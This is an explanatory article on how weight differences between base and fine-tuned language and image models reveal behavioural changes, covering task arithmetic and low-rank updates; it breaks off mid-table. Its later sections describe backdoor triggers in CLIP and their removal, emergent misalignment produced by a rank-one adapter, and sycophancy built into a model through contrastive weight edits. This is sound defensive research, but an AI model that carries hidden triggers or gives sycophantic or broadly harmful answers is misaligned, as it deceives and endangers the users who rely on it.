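# Analyzing weight differences between base and fine-tuned models to locate behavioural changes

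## What a weight difference is and what it shows by itself

A weight difference is a neural network's parameters after a round of training minus its parameters before. For large language models, that training is usually fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a model that can already predict text on a smaller, more selective set of examples, so that it follows instructions, refuses harmful requests or gets better at mathematics. Anyone with both sets of parameters can do the subtraction, without using any test questions. The result shows which parameters changed and by how much. Researchers also want to learn how the model's behaviour changed, including in ways nobody thought to test, so the main question is whether a weight difference can show this or only where parameters moved.

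### Weights, activations and ΔW

Most current language models are transformers, which work on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back to it. Attention blocks carry information between positions, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

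Most of the arithmetic inside a layer is matrix multiplication. The entries of the matrices are the weights, which stay the same for every prompt once training ends. Activations are the vectors that the layers compute for a particular input, so they differ from prompt to prompt. Multiplying an activation a by a weight matrix W gives Wa.

The base model is the model before the fine-tuning under study. For each of its matrices the weight difference is

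ΔW = W_post − W_base

where W_post is the same matrix after fine-tuning. The subtraction makes sense entry by entry because the second model started from the first and has the same architecture. The differences of all the matrices, strung together into one long vector, form a task vector, which researchers can scale, add or subtract.

Comparing two versions of a model to find out what changed is called "model diffing". Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the problem to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018 and compare it to reviewing a software "diff", the lines that changed since the last version. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a forum post by evhub (2019) about the leader of that team, gives an early public description that involves comparing high-level concepts. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to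 Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) defines model diffing as the study of how fine-tuning changes a model's representations and internal algorithms. Besides weights, researchers can compare activations, as in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), next-token scores, as in *Diff Mining* (2026), or behaviour, as in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026).

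### Size, sparsity and rank

A model with seven billion parameters has seven billion differences, so they have to be summarised. The usual measure of their size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries of ΔW. It grows with the number of entries. If every entry of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix changes by 0.001, the norm is 1, while the same change to every entry of a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix gives a norm of 4. *Understanding Affective Adaptation in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026), which compares emotion-recognition models with their bases, therefore treats the norm as a measure of overall change, not change per parameter. It also cautions that larger changes do not necessarily affect the model's behaviour more.

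Dividing the norm of the weight difference by the norm of the original weights gives a relative change, which is easier to compare across layers. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) computes this ratio for a transformer trained on orbital trajectories and then fine-tuned. The ratio stayed below 0.02 in the early blocks and rose above 0.10 in the deep ones. The paper interprets this pattern as support for its hypothesis that fine-tuning overwrote the model's knowledge of physics. The ratio alone does not justify that interpretation, because a block can retain its original function after a relative change of 0.10 or lose it after a change of only 0.01.

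Sparsity is the share of entries in ΔW that are zero or smaller in size than a chosen threshold. It also depends on the number format in which the developer stores the model, because a coarse format can round a small update back to the old value. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) gives an example with a 16-bit and a 4-bit version of a fine-tuned model. In the 16-bit version, the input projections of the Mamba layers (an alternative to attention) accounted for 52% of the change by squared norm, the shared experts (MLP blocks that process every token) for 43%, and attention for 6%. In the 4-bit version, the shared experts did not change, and the Mamba projections' share rose to 78%. The zeros in the shared experts came from rounding, but someone who saw only the 4-bit version might conclude that the training did not need to change them.

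Rank is the number of independent directions in which a matrix acts. The singular value decomposition (SVD) makes those directions explicit by writing the matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ > 0

Each piece takes the component of the input along the unit vector v, multiplies it by the singular value σ, and adds the result to the output along the unit vector u. The vectors with the largest singular values are the leading directions of ΔW. The squared singular values add up to the squared Frobenius norm, so each piece's share of the total can be calculated. Keeping only the k pieces with the largest singular values gives the closest possible approximation of rank k. In a real model nearly every singular value is above zero, even if only slightly, so the useful figure is the number of pieces that account for most of the total. Low-rank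 adapters (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning, fix a small rank in advance.

A sparse change need not have low rank. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with non-zero entries only on its diagonal is 99.9% zeros but has full rank, while a matrix with 0.001 in every position has no zeros and rank one. A researcher can compute size, sparsity and rank without running either model on any prompts.

### From a change in weights to a change in output

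Suppose the matrix receives the same activation a before and after fine-tuning. Its output changes by

W_post a − W_base a = ΔW a

so the effect depends on the input as much as on the weights. Take a difference with two non-zero entries,

ΔW = diag(3, 0.2), and an input a = (0.01, 10).

On the input (0.01, 10), the entry of 3 contributes 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 to the output, while the entry of 0.2 contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2, more than sixty times as much. Yet the first entry makes up 99.6% of the weight difference by squared norm, and the leading direction of the SVD corresponds to it. On an input such as (10, 0.01), the first entry would contribute far more than the second, and we can't tell from ΔW which kind of input the layer receives in practice. If no input ever has a component along some direction, the weights can change by any amount along that direction without affecting the output.

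This example bears on the claim in *Watch the Weights* (2025) that the main directions of ΔW encode key capabilities introduced in fine-tuning. The paper's method also measures how closely activations align with those directions while the model runs. In the example, the input has a cosine similarity of 0.001 with the leading direction and nearly 1 with the other, so this measurement would show which direction the input aligns with, which the decomposition alone does not.

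In a full model the inputs change as well, because earlier layers have also moved. The total change in a layer's output then has two parts:

W_post a_post − W_base a_base = ΔW a_base + W_post (a_post − a_base)

Fine-tuning can change a layer's output by changing the layer's own weights or the input it receives from earlier layers. A layer whose weights did not change can therefore behave very differently after fine-tuning. *Not How Many, But Which* (Sehanobish and Lovering, 2026) found a gap between where weights and predictions changed in models trained on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Training could alter only a small set of adapter entries, chosen because their gradients were large or pointed consistently in one direction. Between 70% and 98% of these entries were in the first five layers, but the models' intermediate predictions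 differed most from the base model's in the later layers.

In the same experiments, the size of a weight change was a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rose from 17.4% to 43.6% on a set of competition-style problems with 10,000 chosen entries, but only to 18.8% with 10,000 random ones. Sehanobish and Lovering report that the random entries had moved by a similar amount overall, but the model's predictions had hardly changed.

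*Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares weight differences with activation differences between two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, one tuned for mathematics and one for general instructions. It ranks every output channel (one row of a weight matrix and the number it produces) twice, first by how far the weights differ and then by how far the activations differ on mathematics or science questions. The top 1% of the two rankings shared between 3.8% and 5.6% of their channels, against 1% expected by chance, so the two measures are related, but only weakly. Both models were already fine-tuned, so this is indirect evidence about a base model and its descendant. A large activation difference also does not prove that a channel matters to the answer.

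### Different weights, same function

Weights can also change substantially while every output stays the same. Suppose a small network has two hidden units with output weights 1 and 5. If an input gives the units the values 2 and 3, the output is 1 × 2 + 5 × 3 = 17. Swapping the two units, along with their incoming and output weights, makes the sum 5 × 3 + 1 × 2, which is still 17. The swap only changes the order of the terms, so the output is the same for every input.

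The output weights changed from (1, 5) to (5, 1), a difference of (4, −4). By itself, with the old hidden values of 2 and 3, this difference would change the output by 4 × 2 − 4 × 3 = −4, but the matching change in the incoming weights cancels it exactly. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general formula for any reordering of hidden units.

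Reordering is one of many such symmetries, which Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. With some activation functions, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the output. In the standard attention formula, the scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product, so an invertible change to one matrix has no effect if a change to the other undoes it. The survey also covers transformations that preserve outputs on only some data, which make it hard to show that a weight change is harmless by running a finite set of prompts.

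Fine-tuning starts from the base weights and tends to stay near them, so it is unlikely to reorder units. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) found that image models trained from the same pretrained weights ended up surprisingly close together. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) looked for reorderings between separate fine-tuning runs of language models and found the units already aligned. Still, swapping units can change the weights without changing the behaviour, so a weight difference alone doesn't show that behaviour differs.

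Ordinary fine-tuning does show a looser form of the same freedom. When Sehanobish and Lovering trained on example answers instead of rewards, training random entries worked nearly as well as training chosen ones in most settings. Qwen2.5-1.5B's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 53.0% to 61.6% with 50,000 random entries, and to about 62% with chosen entries or the full adapter. If training can produce much the same improvement by changing weights in many different places, the location of a change is weak evidence that the behaviour belongs there.

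### Sufficiency, necessity and specificity

Stronger claims need an experiment on the model. A researcher can split the weight difference ΔW into a part P, which they suspect carries the behaviour, and the remainder R, so that ΔW = P + R.

A sufficiency test runs the base model with W_base + P and looks for the behaviour. If it appears, P can produce the behaviour there. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) uses this approach to look for a subset of fine-tuned weights that reproduces what the whole fine-tuned model learned. A necessity test runs the fine-tuned model with W_post − P and checks whether the behaviour disappears. If it does, the fine-tuned model depends on P. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) runs both kinds of test on a Llama model, grafting instruction-tuned weights into the base and restoring base weights in the tuned version.

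Tests of sufficiency and necessity can disagree without either being wrong. For example, a behaviour might appear once some internal signal reaches 1. If two parts of ΔW each contribute 2, either is sufficient, so neither is necessary. If each contributes 0.6, both are necessary and neither is sufficient. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes a similar disagreement for activations, in a small circuit triggered by the words "Nobel Peace". Restoring one neuron's output was enough to bring the behaviour back, but the necessity test also identified an attention head and the word embeddings.

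The conclusion also depends on what the researcher copies. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) distinguishes between copying an attention head's output and copying its weights from a later checkpoint into an earlier one. With copied weights, the head has to compute a new output from the earlier model's activations, so only copying the weights shows that what the head learned is sufficient in the earlier model. Even a successful intervention can mislead about mechanism. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that an edit to activations can change the output as intended through a direction the model does not normally use.

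Specificity needs a separate test, because deleting enough weights from a model that refuses harmful requests will stop the refusals whether or not those weights were specific to refusing. If the model also stops being able to write sentences, they were not. A specificity test checks that other behaviours survive and that changing a random part of equal size does not have the same effect. Passing it supports the claim that P concerns this behaviour in particular and not the model's general ability to function. *Weight Patching* (2026) tests whether other behaviours survive by restoring the neurons found for one task and measuring performance on the others.

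Sehanobish and Lovering tested necessity by setting entries of fully trained adapters to zero, either in order of an importance score or, for comparison, at random. Removal by score reduced accuracy more than random removal in all four of their settings. In the largest case, where the adapter had added 21.6 percentage points of accuracy, the drop peaked at 12.2 points. This is good evidence that the high-scoring entries mattered more than others to the adapter's gains in mathematics. The test measured only accuracy on mathematics, so it doesn't show whether the same entries also supported other abilities.

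## Task vectors: adding and subtracting the whole difference

The simplest part of a weight difference to test is all of it. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the task vector for this purpose:

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

Here θ stands for all the weights of a model. An edit multiplies the vector by a number λ and adds it to the base model:

θ_new = θ_pre + λτ

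Setting λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model and λ = 0 gives back the base model, so the informative experiments use other values of λ, combine several vectors, or add a vector to a model it did not come from.

### Addition, negation and analogy

Adding the vectors of several tasks to one base model should give a model that can do all of them. Ilharco and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning copies of CLIP, a family of models that match images to text, on eight kinds of image, including cars, traffic signs, satellite photographs and handwritten digits. A model with two vectors added kept, on average, 98.9% of the two specialised models' accuracy. With all eight vectors added, the best model kept 91.2%, compared with 99.4% for one model trained on the eight tasks together.

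An analogy combines three vectors to stand in for a missing fourth. To classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews without labelled Yelp data, the same researchers started from a model trained on labelled Amazon reviews and corrected for the difference between the two sites' language:

τ_Yelp sentiment ≈ τ_Amazon sentiment + (τ_Yelp text − τ_Amazon text)

The two "text" vectors came from models trained only to predict the text of the reviews. The language model T5-base's accuracy on Yelp rose from 92.3% after training on Amazon alone to 93.0%. Training on labelled Yelp reviews gave 93.4%, so there was little room for a larger gain.

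Negation subtracts the vector, which moves the base model away from the fine-tuned one. In the largest CLIP model, it cut average accuracy on the eight tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general set of photographs used as the control, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Ilharco and colleagues also tested a random vector scaled to match the task vector's size in each layer. It lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same 2.6 points but lowered accuracy on the eight tasks only to 60.9%, so the effect of negation depended on the task vector's direction and not just its size.

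The paper's term for this, "forgetting", doesn't fit every task. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell to 2.7%, while guessing among ten digits would give about 10%. To score that far below chance, the edited model must still distinguish the digits to some extent.

### Less toxic text from GPT-2

The experiment closest to safety concerned toxic language. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8, then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. They sampled 1,000 texts from each model, prompted with "I don't care if this is controversial", and counted how many an automatic classifier marked as toxic. To check fluency, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better.

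| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Large | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of equal size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | above 10¹⁰ |

Subtraction reduced toxic outputs from 48 to 8 per 1,000, and the random vector had no effect. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to be worse at predicting the toxic comments, eliminated toxic outputs only by ruining the model. This is good evidence that the vector relates to toxicity in particular.

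The perplexity result is weaker than it looks. Ilharco and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 1 and reported results for the largest one that kept perplexity within 0.5 points of the original, so 16.9 is the limit they had set. Perplexity on Wikipedia also measures little besides fluency. A model that could no longer discuss religion or race in a comment thread might still predict encyclopedia articles well.

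The effect was weaker in smaller models. In GPT-2 Medium, toxic outputs fell from 4.3% to 1.8%, compared with 4.2% with a random vector. In GPT-2 Small, they fell from 3.7% to 2.5%, compared with 3.2% with a random vector. This last difference, 25 toxic texts in 1,000 versus 32, could easily be due to chance.

Negation also works less well on a behaviour that the base model already shows strongly. Across the image tasks, models that had gained less accuracy from fine-tuning also lost less when Ilharco and colleagues subtracted the vector. They suggest that when fine-tuning improves a model only slightly, it gives no clear direction to reverse. A failed subtraction is therefore poor evidence that a behaviour has no basis in the weights.

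### Why arithmetic can work in a nonlinear network

Subtracting a small weight change from a neural network usually has roughly the opposite effect to adding it, because almost any smooth function is close to a straight line over a short distance. For example, if f(w) = w² and w = 1, raising w by 0.1 changes f by +0.21 and lowering it by 0.1 changes f by −0.19. Larger changes need not have opposite effects, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. In the same example, raising w by 1 changes f by +3, while lowering it by 1 changes f by −1.

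Fine-tuning usually moves weights only a little, so an early hypothesis was that fine-tuned models stay in the range where the straight-line approximation holds:

f(x; θ_pre + τ) ≈ f(x; θ_pre) + τ·∇f(x; θ_pre)

The gradient ∇f gives how strongly each weight affects the output for the input x. Under this linear approximation, the effects of several task vectors add up, and subtracting a vector has the opposite effect to adding it.

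Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested the hypothesis on CLIP by applying ordinary task vectors to the network's linear approximation. If the network behaved linearly, the approximation should perform about as well as the real network. In the smallest model, adding eight vectors raised average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4% in the real network but only to 57.1% in the approximation. Most of the gain therefore depended on the nonlinear part of the network, so the hypothesis cannot be the whole explanation.

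They proposed a different condition, "weight disentanglement". For two tasks with separate sets of inputs, it requires that

f(x; θ_pre + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = f(x; θ_pre + α₁τ₁) for inputs x from task 1,

that the same hold with the numbers exchanged for inputs from task 2, and that the output for all other inputs stay as it was in the base model. Each vector may change the output in any nonlinear way, provided that it does so only on its own task's inputs. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured departures from this ideal by counting how often the model with both vectors gave a different prediction from the model with only the relevant one. Such disagreements were rare close to the base weights and became common once the multipliers exceeded 1.

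They also point out that disentanglement in this sense is equivalent to task arithmetic working as intended. The definition therefore gives a precise way to measure success, but it does not explain why a network would have the property. A further experiment partly explains this by showing that something in pre-training makes the separation possible. When they fine-tuned the same architecture from random weights, the small model averaged 48.5% when tested on one task at a time, but adding the vectors together gave 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network's 5.3%.

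Linear behaviour would not guarantee the separation either. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025) observe in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning* that even in a perfectly linear model, the term τ₁·∇f(x) can be large for inputs that belong to task 2. The task 1 vector then changes the model's outputs on task 2, even though the effects of the two vectors add linearly.

Task vectors also interfere with each other in ordinary sums. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added all eight vectors, their largest CLIP model kept 88.8% of the specialised models' accuracy and their smallest kept 76.5%. Changes that are orthogonal (at right angles in weight space) can still affect the same output. For example, changing one weight is orthogonal to changing another, but if a unit adds up the contributions of both, each change alters its result. Ilharco and colleagues had noticed that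 vectors for different tasks are nearly orthogonal and speculated that this keeps interference low, but two random vectors with millions of entries are nearly orthogonal as well.

### When tasks are related

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, proved conditions under which addition and negation succeed in a nonlinear transformer, though a very small one, with a single layer and a single attention head. Every input in their setting is a collection of tokens. Its label depends on whether a certain pattern μ or its opposite −μ occurs more often, and the other tokens are irrelevant. Two tasks have patterns μ₁ and μ₂ of length 1, and their relation is the product

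α = μ₁·μ₂

which is near 1 for aligned tasks, 0 for unrelated tasks and negative for contradictory ones. The edited model is θ_pre + τ₁ + λτ₂.

With enough neurons and training, the model is guaranteed to do well on both tasks if α ≥ 0 and λ ≥ 1 − α + β, where β is a small constant. The error on task 1 can grow in proportion to |λ|β, so λ must not be too large. Aligned tasks need a smaller λ because the first task's vector also helps with the second task. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.05, λ = 0.55 is enough. For contradictory tasks, Li and colleagues find no λ that lets the model do well on both.

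When the goal is to remove task 2 and keep task 1, any λ at or below zero works for unrelated tasks, as long as its magnitude is not too large. Contradictory tasks need a negative λ within a range that depends on α. For aligned tasks, the guarantee holds only if α is below 1 by some margin, and it covers only small values of λ at or above zero, so it does not cover subtraction.

These conditions are proven sufficient for data designed to keep the tasks separate. The proof also starts from random weights, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that task arithmetic failed from that starting point in real image models. Li and colleagues' experiments are a better guide than the proof to how far the pattern carries over.

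In one experiment, researchers trained image models to tell odd digits from even ones and varied how well a digit's colour predicted the answer. When the two tasks were nearly unrelated, subtracting the task 2 vector left accuracy on task 1 at 95.0% and reduced accuracy on task 2 to 50.3%, about chance. When the tasks were aligned, no value of the scaling factor λ removed task 2 while keeping task 1. The best result came from not subtracting the vector at all, but the model still scored 90.5% on task 2 because training on task 1 had taught it the same thing.

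When the two tasks contradicted each other, with red meaning odd in one and even in the other, the edited model scored 94.2% on task 1 and 5.0% on task 2. A classifier that looked only at colour would score about 95% and 5%, so the vectors had probably taught the model a rule about colour more than a way to read digits. Someone who saw only the task 1 score would have called this a parity vector.

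Li and colleagues then measured side effects in Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model. They fine-tuned it on two *Harry Potter* books and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted a vector made from the first *Harry Potter* book alone. A score for how closely the model's text matched the original fell by 37% for that book, almost as much (35%) for the second *Harry Potter* book, and by 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*. The drop for *Pride and Prejudice* might come from losing knowledge of English fiction that all three books share, or from general damage to the model, but we can't tell which from these scores.

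### Instruction tuning moved to a new base model

A vector could work only in the exact model it came from. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing*, tested this with Meta's Llama models by taking the difference between the instruction-tuned and base versions of Llama 3 and adding it to the base version of the later Llama 3.1:

θ_new = θ_Llama 3.1 base + (θ_Llama 3 instruct − θ_Llama 3 base)

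At 70 billion parameters, the new model reached about 95% of the average performance of Llama 3.1 instruct without any training. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, it scored 83.9, compared with 66.2 for Llama 3.1 base and 87.7 for Llama 3.1 instruct. This is a stricter sufficiency test of the whole difference than adding it back to its own base, which is certain to succeed.

The gaps on some tests were much larger than the gap in the average. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the new 70-billion-parameter model scored 49.8, close to Llama 3 instruct's 50.0 but well below Llama 3.1 instruct's 66.2. On API-Bank, which tests the use of software tools, the new 8-billion-parameter model scored 51.9, compared with 48.9 for Llama 3 instruct and 82.1 for Llama 3.1 instruct. The difference added to the new model came from Llama 3 instruct, so these results are what one would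 expect if that difference contains what Llama 3's training taught.

The result also suggests that the two base models' weights line up closely, since adding weights entry by entry would make no sense if their hidden units were in different orders. Transfer works between other related models too. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) took differences produced by distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, from two variants of Qwen3-4B and added them to other variants. The difference from the "Thinking" variant matched a more compute-intensive version of the method, while the one from the "Instruct" variant did slightly worse on tasks unlike those in its training.

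### Removing a backdoor from CLIP

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. For example, a small patch might make an image classifier assign any picture containing it to a class the attacker chose. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues removed such backdoors from CLIP by subtracting task vectors (*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, 2025).

They did not find the backdoor by examining the original weight difference. Their main method assumes that the defender knows the attack and has a small set of images with the real trigger. The defender fine-tunes the backdoored model further on these images, which strengthens the backdoor, and takes the resulting change as an estimate of the backdoor's direction:

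τ_trigger = θ_after extra training − θ_backdoored

Subtracting a multiple of this vector from the backdoored model should then weaken the hidden behaviour. A validation set determines the multiple.

On ImageNet, with a patch as the trigger and 2,000 triggered examples, subtracting the trigger vector reduced the attack's success rate from 93.6% to 2.0% and accuracy on clean images from 67.2% to 63.9%. Abdelraheem and colleagues correctly describe this as keeping 95% of clean accuracy. But CLIP's clean accuracy was already 59.6% before the fine-tuning that introduced the backdoor, so the subtraction removed over 40% of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning. The trigger vector evidently contained some of what the model had learned about clean images, or interfered with it.

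The same vector also worked on models trained with other data. Subtracting it from a model trained on SUN397, a set of photographs of scenes, reduced the attack's success from 91.2% to 1.0%, even though the patch made that model predict a different class, so the vector seems to affect how the model responds to the patch in general. With another trigger, noise spread over the whole image, success fell from 99.9% to 5.1%, but clean accuracy fell from 74.8% to 62.9%. CLIP had scored 61.5% on these scenes before fine-tuning, so the edit removed nearly all the useful learning along with the backdoor.

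Knowledge of the trigger made a large difference against BadCLIP, an attack designed specifically for CLIP. In a larger model, subtraction with 1,500 triggered examples cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%. CleanCLIP, a defence that fine-tunes on 100,000 clean examples and needs no knowledge of the trigger, left the success rate at 73.6%.

Abdelraheem and colleagues also tried their method without knowing the trigger. They used DECREE, a program that searches for a small pattern that makes the model represent all images containing it similarly, and built a substitute trigger from the result. In the larger model, this reduced the success rate of two of the attacks to about 1% or less, but 15.3% of patch attacks still succeeded. They could not use this approach against BadCLIP, which DECREE fails to detect. Weight arithmetic can thus remove a backdoor after someone has found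 it or can reconstruct it.

### Subtracting one fine-tuned model from another

Fine-tuning on examples of a behaviour also teaches whatever else the examples have in common, such as their topics, length and style. Contrastive weight arithmetic tries to cancel those shared changes. A researcher fine-tunes two copies of the base model, one towards the behaviour and one towards its opposite, and subtracts the second from the first:

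θ⁺ − θ⁻ = τ⁺ − τ⁻

For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, one copy of a model could learn to agree with users' mistakes and another to correct them in the same style. If each copy's task vector is the sum of a shared part c and a part of its own, so that τ⁺ = c + b⁺ and τ⁻ = c + b⁻, then subtracting τ⁻ from τ⁺ removes c and leaves b⁺ − b⁻. Adding a multiple of this difference to a model's weights should make the model more sycophantic, and subtracting it should make the model less so.

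The cancellation is exact for the shared part of the weights, but the remainder may still affect more than the researcher intended. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) applied the method to refusals, training one copy to refuse and the other to comply. It compared the resulting vector with an edit confined to a chosen part of the network, with both adjusted to refuse harmful requests equally often. The contrastive vector almost always made the model refuse more harmless requests than the narrower edit did. The narrower edit was the paper's own proposal, so an independent comparison would be useful. The result is still plausible, because the contrast between refusing and complying may not include any information about when to refuse.

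### Which part carries the behaviour

In all these experiments the researchers added or subtracted the whole vector. A successful edit shows that the part responsible for the behaviour is somewhere in the vector, but not how large that part is or which layers contain it. The edit also applies the rest of the vector, whose effects go unnoticed unless someone tests for them.

Cao and colleagues found that the differences they studied had larger norms in the feed-forward layers (the MLP blocks) than in attention, and they infer that much of the learned knowledge is in the feed-forward layers. But Llama's feed-forward matrices have more entries than its attention matrices, which by itself tends to make the norms of their differences larger. Moving only the feed-forward part of the difference to the new base model would test the inference more directly.

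The location of a task's changes can also depend on how the developer trained the model. Iurada and colleagues looked for the weights whose changes affect a model's output least, and found that they could identify these weights with data from any one of their tasks. They then fine-tuned only those weights, so a task's changes could not occur anywhere else. They report that the resulting task vectors outperformed existing methods at both addition and negation.

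The effect of a vector also depends on the model's other weights, so an edit that works in one model needs testing again after further training. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) built a behaviour into models by editing certain weight matrices along one direction, then fine-tuned the edited models. In some runs the behaviour largely reverted, yet fine-tuning reversed only 0.4% of the edit on average across all runs, and never more than 2%. Comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning would therefore have shown the edit almost intact even in models that had largely lost the behaviour.

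Researchers have tested how much of a task vector is needed to produce a behaviour by keeping only a few directions of each matrix in the difference, or by discarding most of the individual weight changes at random.

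## Low-rank structure: how many directions carry the learned behaviour

A weight matrix with millions of changed entries may have changed in only a few directions. Researchers began to suspect this while trying to explain how fine-tuning can teach a model with hundreds of millions of parameters a new task from a few thousand examples. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) argued that learning such a task requires adjusting far fewer numbers than the model has parameters.

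### From intrinsic dimension to LoRA

Their method replaces the model's D parameters with a much shorter list z of d numbers:

θ = θ_pre + Pz

P is a fixed random matrix that spreads the d numbers in z over all D parameters, and training adjusts only z. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d that gives a satisfactory result, defined here as 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning. For example, if ordinary fine-tuning reaches 85%, the target is 76.5%.

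Fine-tuning RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million parameters, took about 207 numbers for MRPC, a set of roughly 3,700 sentence pairs labelled by whether they mean the same thing. It took 774 for QQP, a similar set of 363,000 question pairs. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 for MRPC and 8,030 for QQP. When Aghajanyan and colleagues pre-trained a RoBERTa model from scratch, the count needed for later tasks, called the intrinsic dimension, fell as pre-training went on. They infer that pre-training gives a model general representations that need little adjustment for many tasks.

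The 90% target is lenient for tasks with two possible answers, where always giving the more common answer is right at least half the time. A low intrinsic dimension also doesn't imply a low-rank weight difference. Even with a single trainable number, the change to each matrix would be a multiple of a random matrix, which normally has full rank.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, took inspiration from this work and hypothesised that the change to each weight matrix has a low "intrinsic rank". They built the hypothesis into the training method:

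ΔW = (α/r) BA

For a matrix with m rows and n columns, B is m × r and A is r × n, so the rank of their product BA is at most r. Training adjusts A and B while the base weights stay fixed. B starts at zero, so the model is initially identical to the base model. The constant α scales the update. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at r = 8, A and B together contain 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

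Hu and colleagues report that weight updates of rank one or two were enough to adapt GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of up to 12,288. When they used rank-4 updates to only the query and value matrices, the file needed for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. These results show that a model can learn the tasks under a tight limit on rank, but they don't show what rank its update would have had without the limit.

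Discussions of low rank often mix three claims that need different tests. The first is that a low-rank update can be enough to produce a behaviour. Training a low-rank adapter tests only this claim. The second is that fine-tuning without a rank limit also produces low-rank updates. Testing this requires measuring the singular values of the weight difference between the base model and a fully fine-tuned one. The third is that an update's leading directions carry the behaviour, which can be tested by discarding the other directions and running the model.

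### One direction per matrix can be enough

A rank-one update has the form ΔW = bcᵀ, so its effect on an input a is

ΔW a = (c·a) b

A rank-one update computes a single number, c·a, and adds that multiple of a fixed vector b to the matrix's output. This is often enough for simple tasks. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, trained RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks, and the rank-one adapters scored between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points below full fine-tuning. They also cite earlier work in which LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on harder tasks such as writing code.

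Emergent misalignment is a less expected case, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, begins to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues published a setup that produces the effect with a rank-one adapter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reuses their setup on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with a single rank-one adapter in one condition and rank-32 adapters on all the usual matrices in another.

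A single vector b can't contain harmful advice on many subjects. If adding it makes a model misbehave broadly, the later layers must already be able to produce that advice, and the adapter only makes them more likely to do so. The experiment therefore measures how little the weights had to change, not how complex the behaviour is.

A rank-one change can still be large. The standard formula multiplies BA by α divided by the rank. In *An Emergent Mirage*, this multiplier is 256 for the rank-one adapter (α = 256) and only 2 in the rank-32 condition (α = 64). The sizes of A and B matter too, but a high multiplier makes it easier for one direction to have a large effect. The paper also questions whether emergent misalignment is a robust phenomenon. For now, the rank-one adapters are better evidence that one direction can produce the behaviour under particular training settings than that it usually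 does.

### The rank of an unconstrained update

To measure the rank of a real update, Shuttleworth and colleagues used the effective rank, which takes account of how evenly the singular values are spread. It first turns each singular value into a share of their sum, pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σₙ), and then computes

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Ten equal singular values give an effective rank of 10, while one large value among tiny ones gives a result near 1.

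The measurement used RoBERTa-base after training on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The model's update matrices have a rank of at most 768.

| Training | Effective rank of ΔW | Accuracy on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 1 | 86.8% |
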